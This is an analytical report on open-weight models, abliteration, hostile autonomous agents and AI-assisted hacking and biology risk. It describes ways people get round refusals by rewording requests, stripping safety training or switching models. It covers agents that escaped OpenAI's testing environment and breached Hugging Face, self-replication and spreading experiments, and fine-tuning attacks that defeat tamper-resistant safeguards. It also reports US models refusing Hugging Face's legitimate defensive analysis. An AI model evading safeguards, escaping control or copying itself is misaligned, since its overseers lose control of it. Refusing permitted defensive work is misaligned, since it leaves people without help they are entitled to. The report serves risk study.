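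Good free models threaten this business. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers can now download GLM-5.2 and build such a tool themselves, for phishing emails or fraud scripts. A paid service may still suit a buyer who lacks the hardware or patience to do this. But the buyer then has to go through a middleman again, who may keep records of the requests or take the money and provide nothing.

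### Who wants a model that never refuses?

何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Weidmann, the developer of an abliteration tool, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an interest in saying so, and the claim can't be checked against download statistics because they don't record how people use the models.

Law-abiding people may want a safety-stripped model for several reasons. Companies hire security testers to break into their systems, and the testers need attacks that work. Safety researchers strip models to measure the safety gap or, like Carleo and colleagues, to produce insecure code for defensive purposes. A novelist may want help writing a convincing poisoner. Other people are tired of needless refusals, like those on AgentHarm's harmless tasks.

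Most of these people don't need a model that will help with every request. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction underlies abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and would like something between models that developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed. Fewer needless refusals would satisfy the novelist, though probably not the security tester, whose requests often look the same as a criminal's.

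Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but he calls a public collection of them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. They disagree with Weidmann partly about who would be stopped if the models were harder to find. Stokel-Walker notes that determined criminals could strip a model themselves. Removing ready-made copies would therefore mainly affect people with less skill or motivation, including both petty criminals and novelists.

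### Talk, prototypes and real attacks

Some of the evidence of criminal use is only forum discussion. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had got the model to explain how to get around its own limits, and others found that simply claiming to be defending a company was enough. If a cover story works that well, attackers have little reason to strip the model's safety training. Baker added that much of the AI-generated malware seen in real use isn't very good.

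Laboratory prototypes can be mistaken for criminal malware. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models to write its own scripts. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built to test whether such ransomware was possible. The working attacks that Anthropic and Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 were also laboratory work.

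Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that hackers linked to the Russian government used malware in Ukraine that requested commands from an open-weight Qwen model while it ran. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's API rather than running it on private hardware. The commands collected documents and information about the infected computer. They looked like ordinary system administration, so a model with its safety training intact would have been unlikely to refuse. The model wrote a few commands for a program that people had designed, but it did not run the attack.

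### The DeepSeek campaign

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more autonomous case on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker had run an attack campaign mainly with DeepSeek, connected to an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sent one instruction through the messaging app Telegram and left the rest to the agent. The agent compared known flaws by severity and by how widely people used the affected products, then chose its own targets.

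According to IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), the agent went after about 460 targets, largely without human help, and got login cookies from three compromised systems, a success rate below 1%. It still achieved far more than ChaosGPT, which had a similar setup of one human instruction and a loop. A low success rate also matters less when attempts are as cheap as they are with DeepSeek's models.

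The case comes close to a hostile agent, although the hacker seems to have wanted access and data more than destruction. It is less clear whether the hacker used a safety-stripped model. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), Western AI platforms refused the offensive tasks. If that is right, the refusals hindered the hacker, but switching to a more compliant model was enough to get past them. The hacker also may not have run DeepSeek privately, since the company sells access through its own API.

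### The attack on Taiwan

Also in July, hackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) attributes these figures to Dream, the Israeli AI company that discovered the attack. Experts suspected the hackers were Chinese, but neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm it.

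Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). How much the agents did by themselves is less certain. One expert called the attack the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, but the ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and agents such as OpenClaw.

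The role of open-weight models is also unclear. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to open-source AI models, while *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* describes open-source agents. The difference matters because an open-source scaffold such as OpenClaw can run on a closed model. The attack is good evidence that agents can steal government records, but it is much weaker evidence about open-weight models and provides no definite evidence about stripped ones.

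### GLM-5.3 and the missing disaster

GLM-5.3 was a natural test of how much worse such attacks might get. It was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks, and anyone has been able to download it since around the end of August. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences.

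The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in October that these fears looked mistaken. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that even a leak of Mythos would have caused more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates Lambert's post to 6 October and paraphrases it more strongly, as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

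A wave of critical flaws in widely used software became public later that month, reported hacks increased, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was now nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software.

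None of this shows that GLM-5.3 was involved. A surge in disclosed flaws means that people found them, often while trying to get them fixed. Lambert also points out that cryptocurrency companies have long been losing money to hackers. A flaw also does no damage by itself. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it. A limited news search found many tests of GLM-5.3 but no later attack tied to it.

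### What investigators can see

The lack of known cases is less reassuring because investigators usually cannot tell which model an attacker used. They sometimes can when the model is hosted. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025, for example, described a criminal who used the company's programming agent in a data-extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations. Anthropic could reconstruct what happened because the work had passed through its systems. No one has such records for a model on a rented or privately owned machine, and the victim sees only commands and network traffic, which may look like those in any other attack.

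Unit 42 learned so much about the DeepSeek campaign only because the agent mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the session logs and configuration files to outsiders. A more careful operator or a better agent would have left investigators with much less evidence. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent hosted models and careless users of open-weight ones.

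Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that fear of being watched had been holding attackers back. Anyone who used a leading model had to send their plans and secrets to its provider, who might discover them later. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed this problem because an attacker can run a capable agent on eight processors in a warehouse. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's extortion case shows that surveillance didn't deter everyone. Saxe's argument also implies that the attackers who benefit most from open weights are the least likely to appear in a threat report.

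People would still have noticed if stripped copies of GLM-5.3 had crippled power grids or hospitals across a country, even if nobody identified the software. Lambert's observation is therefore decent evidence against the most alarming short-term predictions. It can't rule out a moderate rise in ordinary break-ins, each of which looks like the work of a competent human. A month is also a short period to judge by, since criminals need time to set up a large model and learn what it can do, and victims need time to discover that they have been robbed.

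### The Hugging Face breach

In the most famous agent attack of the summer, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the company's testing environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. The attack did not require a stripped model or a hostile builder.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes dozens of breaches in which agents improvised ways to meet objectives set by people, including one breach of a target that nobody had given them. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to build groups of agents like these on purpose.

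After the breach, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse data from the attack, but the leading US models declined because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. It probably didn't have to strip the model's safety training first, because the unaltered version had readily accepted CAISI's hacking tasks.

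A US company attacked by agents built on US models could not get help from US models and turned to a Chinese one. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

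Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, instead wanted US companies to keep their safeguards but vary access by customer. OpenAI did something like this when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, though only after the breach. This can work well for organisations that have already proved who they are, but is less help to a small company that has never applied when it discovers an intruder.

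### Open-weight models in defence

Defenders also use open-weight models to find flaws before attackers do. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan software for the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source projects.

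The number is a company's own figure from the day it launched a product, but it does show that a model good at attacking software has an obvious peaceful use. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as criminals. But defenders don't necessarily need open weights to benefit. Anthropic gave some organisations restricted access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software without the model being published.

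Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for openness because, if only a few rich organisations have the best tools, everyone else has to face attackers without them. The company recommends limiting the kinds of action agents can take and requiring a person's approval for some steps. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, but its point about smaller organisations is sound. A downloaded model also lets a company examine logs full of passwords and customer data without sending them to an outside provider.

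These are arguments for open weights more than for stripping them. Zabihi and Pelaseyed's mixed results showed that stripping a model does not reliably make it better at security work. Testers have a good reason to strip a model that keeps refusing legitimate work, but stripping one that already cooperates may only make it worse.

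## Is it capability or intent that limits hostile agents?

Both limit hostile agents, and which one matters more depends on the harm. For ordinary hacking, capability is no longer much of a limit. Plenty of people want to steal, and current agents can supply much of the skill they lack. For harm on the scale of human extinction, agents still lack several things they would need, and very few people seem to want that outcome. Nobody has measured how few, so it is unclear how much the rarity of that intent would protect people if agents became capable enough.

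### The case for capability

People who think capability is the limit point out that ChaosGPT appeared within a week of the scaffold it ran on, and that removing a model's refusals costs little. They argue that if anyone can give an agent a destructive goal, somebody eventually will, and safety training won't stop them. On this view, hostile agents have been harmless so far only because they were bad at their task, so each better open-weight model takes away some of the protection and nothing replaces it.

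The claim about refusals is well supported, but the claim about people is weaker. Typing a goal into a ready-made scaffold takes a minute, while a serious attempt could take months of choosing a model, paying for processors, improving the scaffold and avoiding the police. Someone who would type a hostile goal for a YouTube audience may have no interest in doing that work. An agent's ability also depends partly on who builds its scaffold. Counting everyone who might type a hostile goal therefore overstates the number of serious attempts.

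### The case for intent

The rival view is that intent limits hostile agents. Many thousands of people know how to break into company networks or grow viruses, but hardly any of them have tried to kill large numbers of people.

One plausible reason is that such skills take years to learn, usually in places where colleagues might notice a plan, and people who have them tend to have careers and families to lose. Another is that most attackers want something that mass destruction would spoil. Saxe sorts hacking by its goals into theft from individuals, theft from organisations, and campaigns by states or groups close to them. Mass destruction would leave thieves without victims who can pay, and it could bring down the governments that launched it.

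This protection depends on skill and intent rarely occurring in the same person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of a million people, 100 want mass harm and 1,000 have the skill for it. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If an agent then raises the number of people with the skill to 100,000, the expected number with both rises to 10, although nobody's intentions have changed.

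Intent is also hard to measure. A limited search found no estimate of how many people would use an agent for mass harm if they thought it would work. Such attacks are rare, but that could be because almost nobody wants to commit them, or because more people do and give up when they don't know how.

### A simple model of attempts

Suppose that people make N attempts at some kind of harm, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and:

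chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Roughly speaking, intent determines N and capability determines p. The table uses invented numbers.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 10% | more than 99.9% |

With 10,000 attempts, a success rate of one in a million leaves the world fairly safe, while one in ten thousand makes a disaster more likely than not. People who argue that capability is the limit are essentially warning about this kind of rise in the success rate.

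The case for intent is that the real world matches the left-hand column. A hundred attempts, each with a success probability (p) of 0.0001, carry the same 1% risk as 10,000 attempts at p = 0.000001. When the risk is small, it depends only on the product of p and the number of attempts, so halving either one protects people equally. In this model, it makes no sense to call one of them the real limit.

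A new model can raise p within weeks, while the number of people who want mass harm probably changes slowly. So the risk may have been low mainly because few people have that intent, but any increase may still come mainly from greater capability.

Better agents could also increase N, the number of attempts. Cheap agents let one person make many attempts, and some people who would not otherwise have tried may do so once success looks possible.

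### Why real attempts are not independent

Hostile agents would share models, scaffolds and weaknesses, so their attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. For example, there might be a 1% chance that the newest open-weight model is good enough for a certain attack. If it is, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and if it isn't, every attempt fails. The average chance of success per attempt, p, is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. If the model is good enough, though, about 100 attempts succeed. For a given average p, shared weaknesses therefore make a disaster less likely, but much larger if it happens.

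Each attempt also affects later ones. After a successful attack, defenders fix the flaw and the police look for imitators, which lowers p. But the attacker may publish the method, which raises p.

Averages also obscure large differences between attackers. A well-funded team with a one in ten chance of success is more dangerous than 9,999 hobbyists who have almost none. If few people have both the skill and the intent, most of the total risk comes from those few, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of it.

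### Hacking in 2026

A few years ago, it was reasonable to say that capability limited hostile agents in hacking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AI models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. In 2025, the institute also tested its first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

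Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a security newsletter article also published on Lawfare, describes how an unskilled hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained his working files from a compromised computer. He had edited his CV on the same machine, which revealed his full name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. His instructions were often vague, and the agent worked out the remaining steps, from finding possible weaknesses to collecting the data.

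Neither GPT-5.2 nor Opus 4.5 was open-weight or stripped of its safety training. The hacker said he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware. This is an informed guess, but the more autonomous DeepSeek campaign a month later makes it easier to believe.

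Many people who want to steal used to lack the skill for this kind of crime, but agents now largely provide it. The remaining limits are the victims' defences and the thieves' own aims.

To wreck the systems that a whole country depends on, an agent would have to break into many well-defended networks at about the same time. No published test of an open-weight model comes close to showing that ability. Most thieves also have no reason to try. A hostile government might, but it would already have skilled people, so a safety-stripped model would probably add speed and scale more than new ability.

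### What human extinction would require

Hacking alone is unlikely to kill everyone. A long power cut across a continent could kill many people, but survivors elsewhere could repair the damage. An agent aiming at extinction would probably need physical means of killing, money, computing power, the ability to work reliably for months, and a way to survive once people started looking for it. A limited search found studies that test parts of this problem, but none that estimates all these needs together.

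Money and computing power seem to be the easiest to get at a small scale. The person running the agent can rent a processor for a fairly capable open-weight model for $1 to $2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). An agent might also earn or steal what it needs. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the skills a model needs to self-replicate, or set up working copies of itself, including passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

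Those models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. The tasks are simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle. If a plan has 20 stages and each works 80% of the time, the chance that all 20 work is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the agent can try each stage twice, a stage works 96% of the time and the whole plan 44% of the time. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why an agent's errors matter less when nobody notices them and it can try again. An agent may lose only a few minutes when a break-in fails, but a failed attempt to buy dangerous materials may bring the police and rule out a second try.

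### The biology trial

AI researchers worry about viruses more than any other physical means of attack, and making a virus takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

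In the main result, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology, so those filters can't explain why the group with AI did no better.

AI may still have helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to complete more steps of a task before they stopped.

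The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often produced wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because laboratory work involves hand skills that are easier to learn by watching.

The trial is weak evidence about today's models. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and even open-weight ones now outperform those the participants used. The trial was also too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues expected 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

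In other ways, the participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be. They had a fully equipped laboratory and its stock of materials, they had no reason to hide, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks instead of one continuous project.

The UK AI Security Institute's findings are more worrying. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues' results show that such a plan is far short of a finished virus. But the institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link between AI use and success in the cell-growing task. The institute has not published its success rates, so it is hard to say which finding applies more widely.

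Neither group tested an agent. An agent can't do lab work itself, so it would need a person, a robot or a paid laboratory. The trial is a reasonable stand-in for an agent directing an unskilled accomplice, but a much weaker one for an agent working with a trained biologist, who would already have both the skill and the intent.

### Can an open-weight model copy itself?

A hostile agent on one rented machine is easy to switch off. Copies on many machines would be harder to stop and would give the agent more computing power, which is why researchers test for self-replication. Closed models can't easily copy themselves because they have no access to their own weights, but an agent built on an open-weight model can copy or download its weights.

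Early tests did not require agents to gain control of another computer. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, told two agents to start a second copy of themselves on the computer they were already using. Neither agent refused, and the one built on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the one built on Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10. Copying a program on a machine that one already controls is ordinary system administration, not the escape that the title suggests. In some failed trials, the Llama agent overlooked that its copy would need a running language model. In another, an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a problem.

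The same group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. More capable models were generally better at it.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues added the missing step by requiring agents to break into another server and then set up a working copy of a model there. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed ones copied Qwen3.5-122B. The table shows how often the models completed each part against the first target, excluding runs in which they refused.

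| Model | Took full control of the server | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |

Most of the models broke in easily, so the large improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, came from better copying. The servers were deliberately weak, each with one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real servers rarely keep them.

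Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. An equally capable version with its safety training removed might reach 19%.

Air and colleagues also had Qwen3.6-27B spread from a single instruction to three more servers in North America, Europe and Asia. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next server. The researchers had supplied the servers and arranged for each copy to find the next server.

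For copies to multiply in the wild, each one must produce more than one other on average:

new copies per copy = attempts per copy × success rate

At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to attack more than three servers as weak as those in the test to produce one new copy on average. In separate runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the rate fell to 9% at the second server and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need at least 17 targets. The targets also need suitable processors, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle.

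### Spreading to cheap devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could avoid this obstacle by spreading to household devices. They found that GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

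*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report by 华尔街见闻, describes five runs in which GLM-5.2 tried to install a model with 8 billion weights on eight machines in an isolated network. It reached all eight in four runs and seven in the other. The model it installed was far smaller than GLM-5.2 and presumably much less capable, so GLM-5.2 wasn't copying itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They forecast that if small models kept improving at the same rate, those models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026.

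An agent running on such devices would also be very slow. The researchers manually split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. Even two million hijacked devices, roughly the number in the criminal network Kimwolf, would provide only about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors. Renting that much would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. For an operator with money, the advantage of spreading to household devices is that nobody can switch them all off at once.

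Agents' long-term survival is largely untested. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, found that models struggled to keep track of earlier information and to make decisions when several agents worked together. An agent spread over thousands of slow machines would need to do both well.

Models can also try to copy themselves without a hostile instruction. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic working situations and found that the risk of self-copying was widespread but varied greatly with the situation. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025. A hostile agent doesn't need this tendency, because its operator can tell it to spread.

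### Surviving against defenders

Defenders would usually have stronger models than hostile agents use, as long as open-weight models lag behind the best models. They also have more computing power, can inspect their own software before an attacker does, and can protect millions of machines with one fix. But an attacker needs only one way in. Many organisations install fixes late, and some of the weakest, such as small hospitals, may not have access to the best models.

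Speed also favours the attacker at first. In Air and colleagues' tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 figure cited in their paper shows that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. Copying leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual processor use, but companies that work with AI produce the same traces every day.

Ordinary malware is hard to remove for good. Uren describes Operation Endgame, a police campaign that has disrupted several criminal networks since 2024. The Bumblebee malware reappeared five months after police disrupted it, and two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Criminals had to rebuild them by hand, and a capable agent might do that faster. But the police were dealing with theft and fraud. Governments and companies would use far more force against an agent trying to kill everyone, and could disconnect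 whole networks if necessary.

Delaying attackers' access to a dangerous ability can therefore be valuable even if they eventually get it. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it an "adaptation buffer". A four-month buffer helps a lot if people use it to fix flaws, but is almost useless otherwise.

### How much do open weights change?

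Saxe thinks open weights have changed a great deal, because capable agents can now work for attackers in private. He expects criminals to build a market in hosted models stripped of safety training, like the existing markets for stolen passwords and malware. He wants to get the best models to defenders quickly, even if attackers sometimes reach closed models too. In another article, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he points to earlier tools that both sides could use, such as the hacking toolkit Metasploit. People feared those tools as well, and he argues that they ended up helping defenders.

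The best reply is that Metasploit still needed a competent user, whereas the hacker in Addis Ababa got much of his competence from the agent, so past experience with tools may be a poor guide to agents. But a commenter below Saxe's first article was surprised that attackers hadn't made more use of DeepSeek's earlier open-weight models, and suggested that large models are still hard to run privately. If so, open weights have so far changed less than Saxe fears.

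Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos on their desk, by improving security instead of demanding stronger safeguards. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also warns that restricting models could draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. Uren is probably right that controls will fail eventually, but his conclusion doesn't follow if they first delay bad actors long enough for those repairs. His example involved hosted models, whose providers could have reacted to ten warnings about the same customer, but nobody would have received such warnings about someone running downloaded weights.

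Lambert has been more relaxed. In April, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, argued that open-weight models kept up with closed ones on benchmarks but were less dependable as agents in varied situations. He conceded that the danger to computer systems was more concrete than earlier fears about biology. According to a machine-written summary by 4o4-ai, he also objected that having the weights is not enough without the computing power and software to use them well. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), he worried that governments would permanently restrict open models.

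GLM-5.3 is the obvious counterexample to Lambert's April argument, because it came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests within months and a criminal group could afford to run it. His point about software has held up better, because results depend heavily on the scaffold. According to a second summary by 4o4-ai, he also believes that bans can't work because another country would train the models anyway. But very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so an agreement among a handful of governments could still slow the release of such models.

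Anthropic's researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. However, in *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says his main concern is authoritarian states that build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never asked for a ban. Anthropic does want mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

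Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replies that Anthropic's proposals amount to a ban on open weights. Whether they do depends on what happens to a model that fails testing. Only the developer of a closed model can add filters and identity checks and try again, so the same pass mark would block more open releases. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) objects instead that attackers can breach or misuse closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

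The letter also argues that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, and Saxe and Uren also put their hopes in better defence. This argument is strong for software, where one fix can protect every user within days, but much weaker for biology, because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new virus. An open-weight model that could guide a beginner through making such a virus would therefore be far more dangerous than GLM-5.3, even if very few people wanted to use it that way.

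## Can open weights be released so that removing safety training gains little?

On current evidence, this is possible only for some abilities. Developers can try to make safeguards hard to remove, or they can leave a dangerous ability out of the model so that removing its refusals reveals nothing useful. No safeguard designed to resist removal has held up well when outsiders tested it. Leaving the ability out has worked for specialised biology knowledge in small models, but much less well for hacking. Developers can also test copies with the safety training removed before a release, or delay publishing the weights, though few report doing either.

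### Training a model against its attackers

The best-known attempt to make safeguards stick is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built it by attacking their own model over and over. They began with a copy of Llama 3 8B in which they had already suppressed knowledge related to weapons. They fine-tuned a temporary copy to bring the knowledge back, measured how much had returned, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less next time. They did this for 750 rounds, and each round also penalised the model for losing ordinary abilities:

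total penalty = a × (recovery after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

Here *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. A larger *a* makes the model harder to attack but usually less useful.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured the attacker's recovery. Training the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible disrupted only the first few steps of each attack (a step is one adjustment of the weights), and the attacker soon caught up. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

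Tamirisa and colleagues then ran up to 26 real fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions testing weapons-related knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The last column shows results for the best of the earlier methods they compared.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best earlier method after attacks |
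|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These are strong results, but the model's accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. TAR was also far less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After five attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary safety-trained one, a difference that someone who wanted a stripped model would hardly notice.

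### What outside testers found

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning unlike those it had trained against. Two groups that tested TAR independently, including Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite both groups in *Deep Ignorance* and decided not to use TAR in their own experiments, partly for these reasons.

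An attacker doesn't have to use fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration on Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and with a second defence, meant to wreck the model's general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. On AdvBench, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 0% to 96% with the second defence, and from 4% to more than 60% with TAR. On another set of requests, TAR held the share to 26%, compared with 85% for a model with ordinary safety training.

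TAR therefore gives some protection even against an attack it wasn't designed for. These figures may understate that protection, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it, and a person using only one edited version would succeed less often. The researchers also trained models to resist abliteration, but this lowered the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

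*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, with 40 variations of each attack on each model. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including TAR, with weights published by the defences' own developers. For each model, the researchers picked the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. All 21 scored at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing their harmful answers were.

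The limit on lost ability makes this result more convincing than most. Hossain and colleagues found that without such a limit, some attacks produced models that looked very harmful but may have been too damaged to be useful to anyone.

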